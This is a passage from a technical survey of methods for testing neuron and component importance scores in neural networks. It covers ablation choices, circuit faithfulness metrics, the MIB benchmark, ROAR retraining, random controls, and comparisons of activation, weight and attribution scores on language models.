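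Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Cutting individual edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher figures. Ablating at every text position gave lower figures. Replacing the means with values from another prompt also gave lower figures, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Using more prompts to compute the means raised the figure. Some combinations gave results above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matches the discoverers' hypothesis cuts edges at specified positions, and its median was well over 100%.

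A circuit's logit difference, as a percentage of the full model's, also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The circuit's discoverers divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead and got substantially higher figures.

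The figures also varied widely between prompts. Those for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had figures in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

These differences matter when researchers compare studies. Miller and colleagues classified seven earlier studies by six choices, such as what to ablate and where, and no two used the same combination. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while under mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name, it only has to choose the right one. Researchers therefore need to report the replacement value, the positions, the formula and the spread across prompts with any faithfulness figure.

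### Predicting new interventions

Deletion and retention mostly test the order of the scores. Using the scores to predict the size of effects not measured when computing them is a more demanding test, because the predictions can be wrong in size as well as in rank. COAR did this for newly drawn random ablations.

The test is harder the more the new interventions differ from those used to compute the scores. The smallest change is to draw new random subsets of units, of the same size and on the same input. Larger subsets, new inputs, a different replacement value and deliberately chosen subsets all make the test harder, and they are closer to what someone pruning or editing a network will do. The prediction error should be reported in the units of the output, because a correlation can be high even when the predicted effects are far too large or too small.

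### Networks with a known mechanism

None of these tests can show whether a selection contains the right units, because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary trained network. One alternative is to test on networks built to use a known mechanism. The tool Tracr builds such networks by compiling short programs into transformer weights, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of trained networks.

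Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow chosen programs. They assigned each variable of the program to a component of the transformer. During training, they ran both on one input, replaced the values of a variable and its component with their values from another input, and penalised any difference between the transformer's output and the program's. With this penalty alone, unassigned components can still do part of the computation, so they also replaced those components' values with ones from another input and penalised any change in the transformer's output.

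The collection has 86 networks, 85 built from Tracr programs and one that does a simplified version of indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of them and scored each method by area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen planted edge above a randomly chosen unplanted one. ACDC, which patches edges one by one and discards those with little effect, beat three of the others. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly.

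That ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because they trained the networks until every test intervention on the validation data gave the required output. Small gradients put gradient-based scores at a disadvantage they may not have in ordinary networks.

Which components appear to matter also depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only the planted components had an effect, but under zero ablation other components did too. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. Another explanation is that the training penalty allows an unassigned component to add a constant to the output, as unit A does in the invented network, and only zero ablation removes that constant.

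Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in a compiled Tracr network. One edge carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, but replacing its value with one from another input leaves it intact. Three search methods that patched from other inputs, or approximated such patches, seemed to make mistakes when compared with a reference circuit defined by zero ablation. When the reference circuit was defined by patching, all three recovered it perfectly.

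Planted networks are good for exposing methods that fail on easy cases, but success on them is less informative because the networks are tiny, each performs one task, and the planted parts are attention heads and MLP layers, not neurons. They also probably contain few backups, because a backup that took over for a patched component would preserve the original answer, which the training penalises.

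### When the score and the test use the same intervention

A score defined by zeroing units has an advantage in a test that zeroes units. In the invented network at x = 2, where y = A + B + 4·min(C, 1) = 11, zero ablation ranks the units in the order A, C, B, while patching from x = 0 ranks them C, B, A. The table shows how y changes as a deletion test removes the units in each order.

| Order of removal | Test | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
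|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (from zeroing) | Zeroing | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A (from patching) | Zeroing | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A, C, B (from zeroing) | Patching | 11 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| C, B, A (from patching) | Patching | 11 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Each ranking makes y fall faster in the test that uses the same intervention as its scores. This happens because the score and test match, not because one ranking was computed more accurately than the other.

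Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents MAttr, which instead learns from patching everything outside the selected set. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one setting per model beat MAttr on kill in twelve and lost to it on faithfulness in eight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method was trained on.

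A score has an advantage when it is tested with the same intervention that produced it, such as a deletion test of a score computed by deletion. Testing on new prompts keeps a ranking from looking good because of chance features of the original sample, but it doesn't remove this advantage. A retention test is more independent of how the score was computed. So is a test with a different replacement value, such as the mean activation for scores computed by patching.

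However, changing the replacement value can also change which effect the test measures. A ranking from patching should not put unit A first, but it will score worse for this on a test that zeroes A. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes matter. They swapped some components of known circuits for others to produce many circuits of equal size. They computed each circuit's faithfulness from the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model (or, on one task, a valid answer). For this count, the excluded parts always took their values from other prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness has the lower count.

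On four tasks in pretrained language models, the faithfulness test misranked 4% to 8% of pairs of altered circuits when it also took its replacement values from other prompts. When it used zeros instead, the misranking rate on a task about comparing years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher gave the right kind of answer 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other. For circuits found by real search methods, the test misranked 13% to 24% of pairs even when the replacement value stayed the same.

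Geng and colleagues treat the answers as the standard and the faithfulness score as at fault. But their standard is itself a retention test with values from other prompts, so the 53.4% shows only that two interventions disagree and can't establish which one is right. Some misranking is also unavoidable when one measure compares whole distributions, the other compares single answers, and each uses 100 prompts. They suspected that replacing the excluded parts changes the conditions in which the kept parts operate. A further experiment gives this explanation more support, because restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings they had picked out.

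When changing the intervention, it is safest to keep the question the same. For example, a score based on swapping names can be tested on new names and new sentence templates, using matched inputs for both deletion and retention. If the score then fails only under zero ablation, units like A are a likely reason.

### Retraining after removal

Ablation can hurt a network's performance because it removes information or because it produces a state that never occurred in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these effects for pixel removal. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from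 the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. Gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine scores over several noisy copies of the image did far better.

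ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the scores, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each condition.

Deleting internal units and retraining from random weights cannot test their scores, because the filters in a layer are interchangeable before training. The expected accuracy is the same whichever ten filters are deleted. Continuing to train from the existing weights avoids this problem, but it measures how easily the remaining units can compensate for the deleted ones. That is useful for pruning with retraining, whereas a causal-effect score describes the network as already trained.

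A worse explanation can also get a better ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, where the label equals the first pixel. If some models rely on the second pixel, a method that correctly reports which pixel each model relies on will sometimes remove the second, and the label can still be read from the first. A method that ignores the model and always reports the first pixel removes the label every time, so it gets a better ROAR score.

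They then blurred real pixel scores. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A similar filter that spreads out the highest values improved it in 74.

### Random controls

ROAR favours blurred scores because using them removes connected patches of the image. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each bird photograph, without using any information about the model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle.

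A random control has to match the selection in everything except the scores. For units, this means taking as many from each layer as the selection does. An early convolutional layer may have only a few dozen filters, all of which feed the rest of the network, so removing any ten of them can do great damage. Removing a selection concentrated in that layer would do much more damage than removing random sets drawn from the whole network, even if the choice of filters within the layer was no better than random.

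Comparing the chosen set with one random set isn't enough, because random sets differ in how much damage they cause. A researcher can draw 99 matched random sets and rank the chosen set among them by damage. If the chosen set causes more damage than all 99, the probability of that happening by luck is 1%.

A second control is to run the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Units in an untrained network also have causal effects, so large scores there are not errors. But if the selected units make up as small a share of the untrained network as of the trained one, and account for as much of its output, the result reflects the architecture or the search procedure rather than what the network learned. This comparison has to measure the change in the output itself, because an untrained network's accuracy is already at chance.

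Passing both controls shows only that the scores contain some information about what this network learned, not that they are better than other scores.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks, models, counterfactual inputs and formulas so that methods can be compared on equal terms. The part on component scores uses indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, which consists of school science questions in an easy and a hard version. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it performs well. One test set is private, so researchers have to submit their circuits to get results on it.

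The benchmark takes the highest-scoring components as a circuit and gives everything else its counterfactual value. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Unlike the percentage that Miller and colleagues examined, this ratio subtracts what remains when no circuit is left.

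Faithfulness depends on circuit size, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and computes two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, increases when the circuit includes components that push towards the right answer, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full network, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues select the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the highest absolute scores for CMD.

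Large circuits have the most influence on both areas. Joining the ten points with straight lines gives the circuit with half of the edges 40% of the total weight, while the circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together get less than 2%. A method whose circuits recover none of the network's performance until every edge is included still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is about what random edges get.

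This table gives CMD for some of the methods, and AUROC for one small network with a planted circuit. The test used counterfactual inputs, as did the scores in every row except the one marked "mean".

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, colours | Llama, easy ARC | Planted circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
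| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Neuron attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with a path through the inputs was best on average on both measures. The two EAP rows show the advantage of matching the scoring method to the test. Scores from counterfactual inputs beat scores from means in all four language-model columns, as Mueller and colleagues expected. They did slightly worse at finding the planted circuit, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the retention test.

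### Why exact effects did not always win

Exact edge patching has no approximation error, and it had the lowest (best) CMD on indirect object identification in GPT-2, at 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.49, much worse than that of the gradient-based approximations of the same effects.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes the average effects noisier. It also measures each edge in an otherwise intact network, while the test replaces most of the edges at once. But the gradient methods also score each edge separately, and UGS, which learns from removing many edges at once, wasn't the best either (0.03 on this task).

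Noise can't fully explain these results, because too few examples would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, and exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28 on the planted circuit. Another possible reason is that integrated gradients along a path through the inputs measure slopes while the whole network moves from one input to the other. Those intermediate states may resemble the test, in which much of the network has counterfactual values. Nobody has yet tested this against the other explanations by giving all the methods the same examples.

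Exact effects did much better in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, which scored attention heads. They averaged each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. Across fifteen model-task combinations, exact patching averaged 0.64 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.47 on net, almost the same as JuntaLearner with one setting per model (0.65, 0.59 and 0.48). Ranking the heads by the absolute values of the same effects lowered the averages to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. So how a researcher uses scores to select units can matter more than whether the scores allow for interactions.

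The result in *MIB* shows that exact scores can predict poorly which components will work together once the rest are removed. It is no reason to distrust an exact score as a measure of one unit's effect.

### Why neurons scored poorly

Neuron-level selections had much worse CMD than edge-level ones, and on the science questions in Llama they were barely better than random. Much of this follows from how the benchmark counts size. It treats a component as equivalent to all its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a fraction of each of them:

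size of C = sum over edges (u, v) in C of (selected neurons in u) / (all neurons in u)

Suppose a component has 768 neurons and feeds 100 later components. An edge-level method can send the component's entire output to the one later component that needs it, which adds 1 to the circuit's size. In a neuron-level method, each neuron adds 100/768, or about 0.13, because its value goes to all 100 destinations. A neuron-level circuit of size 1 can therefore include only about 8 of the 768 neurons. The rule is reasonable for comparing the sizes of circuits, but a low result under it doesn't mean that the neurons' scores are inaccurate.

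"Neuron" here also means any coordinate of a component's output vector, not an entry of an MLP's hidden layer. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well scores would work for hidden-layer neurons, where Arora and colleagues found small circuits.

The CPR results are more mixed. Neuron attribution patching with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method on the multiple-choice questions about colours in Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), so Mueller and colleagues' statement that such circuits do poorly on both measures is too broad.

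### The shared task and later results

A workshop on interpreting language models used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG, then combined the average with a learned selection of edges. Another recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. A third scored whole paths from input to output.

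The combined method raised CPR on indirect object identification to 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG with a path through the inputs. CMD, where lower is better, had little room to improve on this task because the best earlier methods already scored 0.01 to 0.03. Dropping unstable edges gave equally low CMD on this task but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, where ordinary EAP scored 0.09. The path method followed the same pattern as exact edge patching, with a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

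Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. Small differences in their tables mean little, because the results come from different test sets. The figures for the earlier methods match those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, while the new entries come from the private one. On the private set, exact edge patching had a CPR of 2.39 in GPT-2, so the combined method is barely ahead of it there.

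In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP, their method that uses a single backward pass, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. Later that year, the two area measures, CMD and CPR, gave conflicting results. On an extended version of the benchmark, *Matryoshka attribution* reports CPR values of around 8 on some tasks, where random selections get about 0.26. Since a circuit that matches the full model scores 1, these circuits give the right answer a much larger advantage than the model does.

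Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with their own on twelve combinations of model and task from the original benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of this overshoot. Its average CMD works out to about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random edges scored about 0.7 in the original benchmark, so the circuits that score best for promoting the right answer can be worse than random ones at reproducing the model's behavior.

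## Causal scores against activation, weight and correlation scores

Many researchers rank units without intervening on them. They measure how strongly each unit responds, how large its weights are, or how well its activation correlates with the output. Most of these scores need at most one forward pass per input, so researchers can compute them for millions of units. The resulting rankings can differ greatly from those based on causal effects.

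### Four cheap scores

Write hᵢ for unit i's activation, Wᵢⱼ for the weight on its j-th input, and Xⱼ for the value of that input.

- Mean activation: the average of |hᵢ| over inputs and text positions
- Weight magnitude: the average of |Wᵢⱼ| over j
- Weight times activation: Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| · RMS(Xⱼ), where RMS is the root mean square over the data
- Correlation: corr(hᵢ, s), where s is the network's score for a class

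The third adapts Wanda, a pruning method that Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). Wanda scores each weight as |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖, where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j over the data. It compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, and removes the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. It therefore doesn't rank units against each other, but other researchers later did so by summing the scores over each row.

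The first three scores describe the unit and its inputs, but not what happens to the activation afterwards. Correlation uses the output, but a unit can vary with the output without affecting it.

Take a network with two units, P = 10x and Q = x, where x is 0 or 2 equally often. The output is y = Q, so P has no influence on it.

| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 10 | 1 |
| Weight magnitude | 10 | 1 |
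| Weight times activation | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Correlation with y | 1 | 1 |
| Average drop in y when zeroed | 0 | 1 |

Three of the scores that take little compute rank P far above Q, and correlation ranks them equal. P correlates perfectly with the output because both depend on x.

Correlation can also miss a unit that has an effect. Suppose u and v vary independently, two units compute P = u and Q = v − u, and the output is y = P + Q. The output equals v, so its correlation with P is zero. But setting P to zero changes the output to v − u, because Q still subtracts u.

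### Correlation with the class score

*PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) ranks the filters of a convolutional network by a more flexible kind of correlation. The name combines PCA (principal component analysis) with ACE, which here stands for alternating conditional expectation, a regression method published in 1985. Causal researchers also use ACE to mean the average causal effect, but PCACE involves no intervention.

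To score a filter for one class, they run several hundred images of the class through the network. For each image, they record every entry of the filter's activation map and the class score before the softmax. PCA compresses the entries into fewer numbers, X₁ to Xₚ. ACE then looks for the functions θ and φ₁ to φₚ that minimise

E[(θ(Y) − φ₁(X₁) − … − φₚ(Xₚ))²]

where Y is the class score and θ(Y) has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The filter's PCACE value is the absolute correlation that results, between 0 and 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it can detect curved relationships, and it uses the whole activation map instead of its average.

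In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the filters with the highest PCACE values often responded to something other than the object being classified. For the class "Egyptian cat", the second-ranked filter in the first convolutional layer responded to whatever was next to the cat, while a filter that responded to the cat came last. Casacuberta and colleagues conclude that filters encode more than the main object. But if some backgrounds tend to appear in pictures that get high cat scores, a background filter would have a high PCACE value whether or not the network used that filter.

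The same problem affects their study of a network that predicts air pollution from photographs of London streets. One of the top-ranked filters detects trees. They take this as evidence that the ranking works, since trees plausibly help to predict pollution. Detecting trees shows that the filter contains relevant information, but not that the prediction depends on it.

They also fed the networks artificial images, each designed to produce a high score for one class. The filters' mean and maximum activations on these images had no clear relationship with their PCACE values, so scores that take little compute can also disagree with each other.

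Casacuberta and colleagues removed no filters and left pruning to future work. They thought that removing units one by one, as Bau and colleagues had done, would take too much computation. It would for a whole large network, but ResNet-18's first convolutional layer has 64 filters, so ablating each one on 300 images takes only 19,200 forward passes.

In language models, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares its zeroing score with information gain, another score that involves no intervention. It divides a neuron's activations into eight equally filled ranges and calculates

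information gain = H(Y) − Σ_b P(b) · H(Y | b)

Here Y records whether a prompt is about computer networks, b is the range the activation falls into, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula does not use the model's output, so the two rankings can disagree. The study abbreviates information gain to IG, which elsewhere usually means integrated gradients.

### Adding the outgoing weights or the gradient

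Unit P would score zero on any measure that included its outgoing weight. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. This product, |hᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖, is the length of the vector that neuron i adds to the MLP layer's output, though later layers may cancel that vector or be unaffected by it.

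The study uses this score instead of gradients because the score needs no target answer, avoids noisy gradients, and allows comparisons across languages and kinds of input. But without a target, the score doesn't show whether a neuron affects the behaviour under study or something else. The study therefore also relies on experiments that mask or retrain the selected neurons.

The other option is to multiply the activation by the gradient, which *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* treats as an estimate of the effect of zeroing the neuron. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares the two options. It selects the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt, forms groups from them, and measures the groups' coverage with causal tests. For the first 10,000 groups, including the gradient more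 than tripled the coverage, from 2.72% with activation alone to 9.94%, while multiplying the activation by the outgoing weight raised it only to 2.74%. Shuffling neurons between groups within each layer gave slightly better coverage than any of the activation-only scores.

### Seven scores on five language models

The most extensive comparison so far is by Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They tested the first three cheap scores, a random ranking, and three attribution scores, which trace the output back through the network:

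- integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a zero baseline
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the first
- a consensus score, which averages a row's ranks under the other two

They computed the scores on 128 passages of Wikipedia text and ranked all the weight rows in each model's attention and MLP layers together. The smallest model had 376,832 rows and the largest had 3.5 million. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked share of the rows, without retraining, and measured perplexity on other passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that guesses uniformly among N tokens has a perplexity of N.

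This table gives the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. A good score should keep it low.

| Score | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Weight magnitude | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.05 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
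| Weight times activation | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Mean activation | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Consensus | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |

The attribution scores did far better in every model. Removing the 30% of rows with the lowest mean activation made Llama-3.1-8B predict text slightly worse than uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

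A perplexity of 98 still means serious damage. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight question-answering and language tasks fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients. With LRP it fell to 29%, about the same as with mean activation (30%). The differences were larger when only 10% of the rows were zeroed, with accuracy at 58% for integrated gradients, 33% for LRP and 28% for mean activation.

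Gemma-3-12B was an exception at this level. Zeroing the bottom 10% of rows by mean activation or by weight times activation left its perplexity at exactly 19.0, while zeroing the bottom 10% by the attribution scores raised it to between 36 and 57. This suggests that the rows chosen by the first two scores do nothing on text. Gemma also accepts images, so these rows may belong to its image encoder. Zeroing the bottom 15% raised the perplexity to 680 for mean activation and about 15,000 for weight times activation.

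### Reproducible but wrong

Eswar and colleagues compared scores for Llama-3.1-8B computed from only 8 passages with scores computed from all 128. This tested whether the ranking stays the same on different data, which is one reason a researcher might trust it.

| Score | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Overlap of bottom 30% (Jaccard) | Perplexity without bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times activation | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
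| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst for choosing rows to remove with little harm to the model. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B. Weight times activation is stable because it depends mostly on the weights, which don't change with the data. On Llama, using more passages made this ranking worse, and the perplexity rose from 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128.

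Integrated gradients were both more stable and more accurate than LRP, so instability isn't a sign of quality either. Stability shows how precisely a procedure measures something, but not whether it measures the effect of removing a unit.

### Which rows, or which layers?

Ranking the rows of all layers together determines both how many rows to take from each layer and which ones. Attribution scores were highest in early and middle layers, while weight magnitude and weight times activation were highest in late layers. The two weight-based scores may therefore have failed mainly because they took too many rows from the wrong layers.

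Eswar and colleagues separated the two decisions by keeping the number of rows a method took from each layer but choosing the rows within the layer at random. The table gives the perplexity with 30% of rows zeroed.

| Rows zeroed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the whole model | 762,286 | 7.2 million |
| LRP's rows | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, LRP's number per layer | 459 | 649 |
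| Integrated gradients' rows | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, integrated gradients' number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |

Eswar and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain the success of the attribution scores, because neither control matches the consensus score. This holds for integrated gradients, since the rows it chose did more than ten times better than random rows from the same layers. But the rows LRP chose did slightly worse than random rows from the same layers, so its advantage over a random ranking came entirely from its choice of layers.

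LRP may rank some important rows near the bottom. Zeroing only the 5% of rows it ranked lowest raised Llama's perplexity from 10.6 to 71. With 30% of rows zeroed, averaging LRP's ranks with randomly shuffled ranks lowered the perplexity from 830 to 119.

None of the controls tests a score that needs little compute with the number of rows per layer taken from integrated gradients. Ranking rows by mean activation within each layer, using those numbers, would show how much of that score's failure comes from comparing layers on different scales. The poor results for weight times activation don't apply to Wanda itself, which compares weights only within the same output.

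Another control zeroed the rows that LRP put in its bottom 30% but integrated gradients did not. The perplexity on Llama was 28, lower than the consensus score's 66, and Eswar and colleagues take this as a sign that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal. But the two methods share about two thirds of their bottom 30%, so only about 10% of all rows were zeroed, unless the researchers added more to reach 30%. Zeroing the consensus score's lowest 10% gave a perplexity of 16.

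### The distribution-shift objection

As with other ablations, the damage from zeroing 30% of a model's rows may come from unfamiliar internal states rather than from the loss of what the rows contributed. Eswar and colleagues reply mainly with their summary measure:

gap = perplexity without the top-ranked rows − perplexity without the bottom-ranked rows

Both halves zero the same number of rows, so they argue that any general disruption from zeroing cancels out. They add that a random ranking gives a gap near or below zero, which would show that zeroing alone doesn't create a difference.

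The figures don't support the first argument. For integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap is about 1,400,000 − 98, so almost all of it comes from the top-ranked rows. If the second term were a thousand times larger, the gap would shrink by only 7%. On Qwen3-8B, weight magnitude has a gap of 1.65 billion, 44 times LRP's, even though zeroing its "unimportant" rows also destroys the model. Zeroing equal numbers of rows doesn't necessarily disrupt the model equally either, because zeroing a row with large outputs moves the model further from its normal states than zeroing one with small outputs.

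The random ranking is no better as a reference. Its top and bottom are interchangeable, so the expected gap is zero. The measured gaps were −117,000 on Llama-3.1-8B and −3 billion on Gemma, where LRP's gap was 2.4 million. Once a model has broken down, differences of this size reflect how confidently it makes wrong predictions.

Two further arguments come from a separate experiment on refusal, where random rows from the same layers did not reproduce the effect and the edited models still answered most harmless requests. Both results are good evidence for that experiment, but they don't show what caused the collapse in this experiment.

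The perplexities for the bottom-ranked rows are more informative by themselves. If a model still works after losing 30% of its rows, neither the missing rows nor the unfamiliar states did much harm. If it fails, either could be the cause. Someone who wants to prune without retraining doesn't need to know which, because the rows were unsafe to delete either way. But the collapse after deleting the rows ranked lowest by mean activation doesn't prove that those rows carried important information.

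### Estimates against exact effects

The best scores in this comparison were gradient and relevance estimates. Eswar and colleagues didn't rank rows by the measured effect of zeroing each one, which would have taken about 1.4 million runs per batch of text on Llama-3.1-8B. The results therefore show that tracing a unit's influence on the output helps, but they don't show whether exact interventions would do better.

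In the refusal experiment, LRP and integrated gradients both made chat models refuse harmful requests more often, though the Jaccard overlap between their top rows was only 3% to 6%. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but LRP did better in three of five on Qwen3-8B.

Exact effects can be unreliable for a different reason. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked single neurons by the effect of ablating them, once on each half of the data, in a model with 8,960 neurons per MLP layer. The two rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.059, where 0 is chance. The study concludes that one neuron's effect is smaller than the numerical error of the computation, and that effects became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons.

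Adding up the effects of ablating individual neurons did not predict the effect of ablating them together. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum was negative in every group, but ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of them.

This result concerns importance for reasoning in general, which probably depends on many neurons that each contribute very little. A rank correlation over all neurons also gives little information about the few with large effects. But the result does show that a ranking from exact ablation needs to be checked on fresh data like any other ranking.

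### When methods agree with each other

Mean activation and weight times activation ranked Llama-3.1-8B's rows similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88, and both failed the removal test. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a milder version of the problem among attribution scores. SHAP methods use Shapley values to divide a prediction among its inputs.

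The researchers scored features from a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. These features are learned directions, so the results may not hold for single neurons. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a film review is positive, and explained its predictions with SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times activation (measured from an average baseline). To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time and recorded the change in GPT-2's own logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

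Across 116 features with a nonlinear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were lower, at 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times activation. The 0.20 correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the effects. With a linear probe, the three methods are identical and again failed to predict direction, but the probe's plain weights predicted it with a correlation of 0.41.

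Much of the gap may arise because the scores explain what the probe uses, while the effects measure what GPT-2 uses. A probe can rely on a feature that the rest of GPT-2 does not use, just as unit P correlates with y without affecting it. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether explaining a probe identifies the features that affect GPT-2's output, but a weaker test of SHAP itself. For a fair comparison, SHAP would have to be applied to GPT-2's own logit difference.

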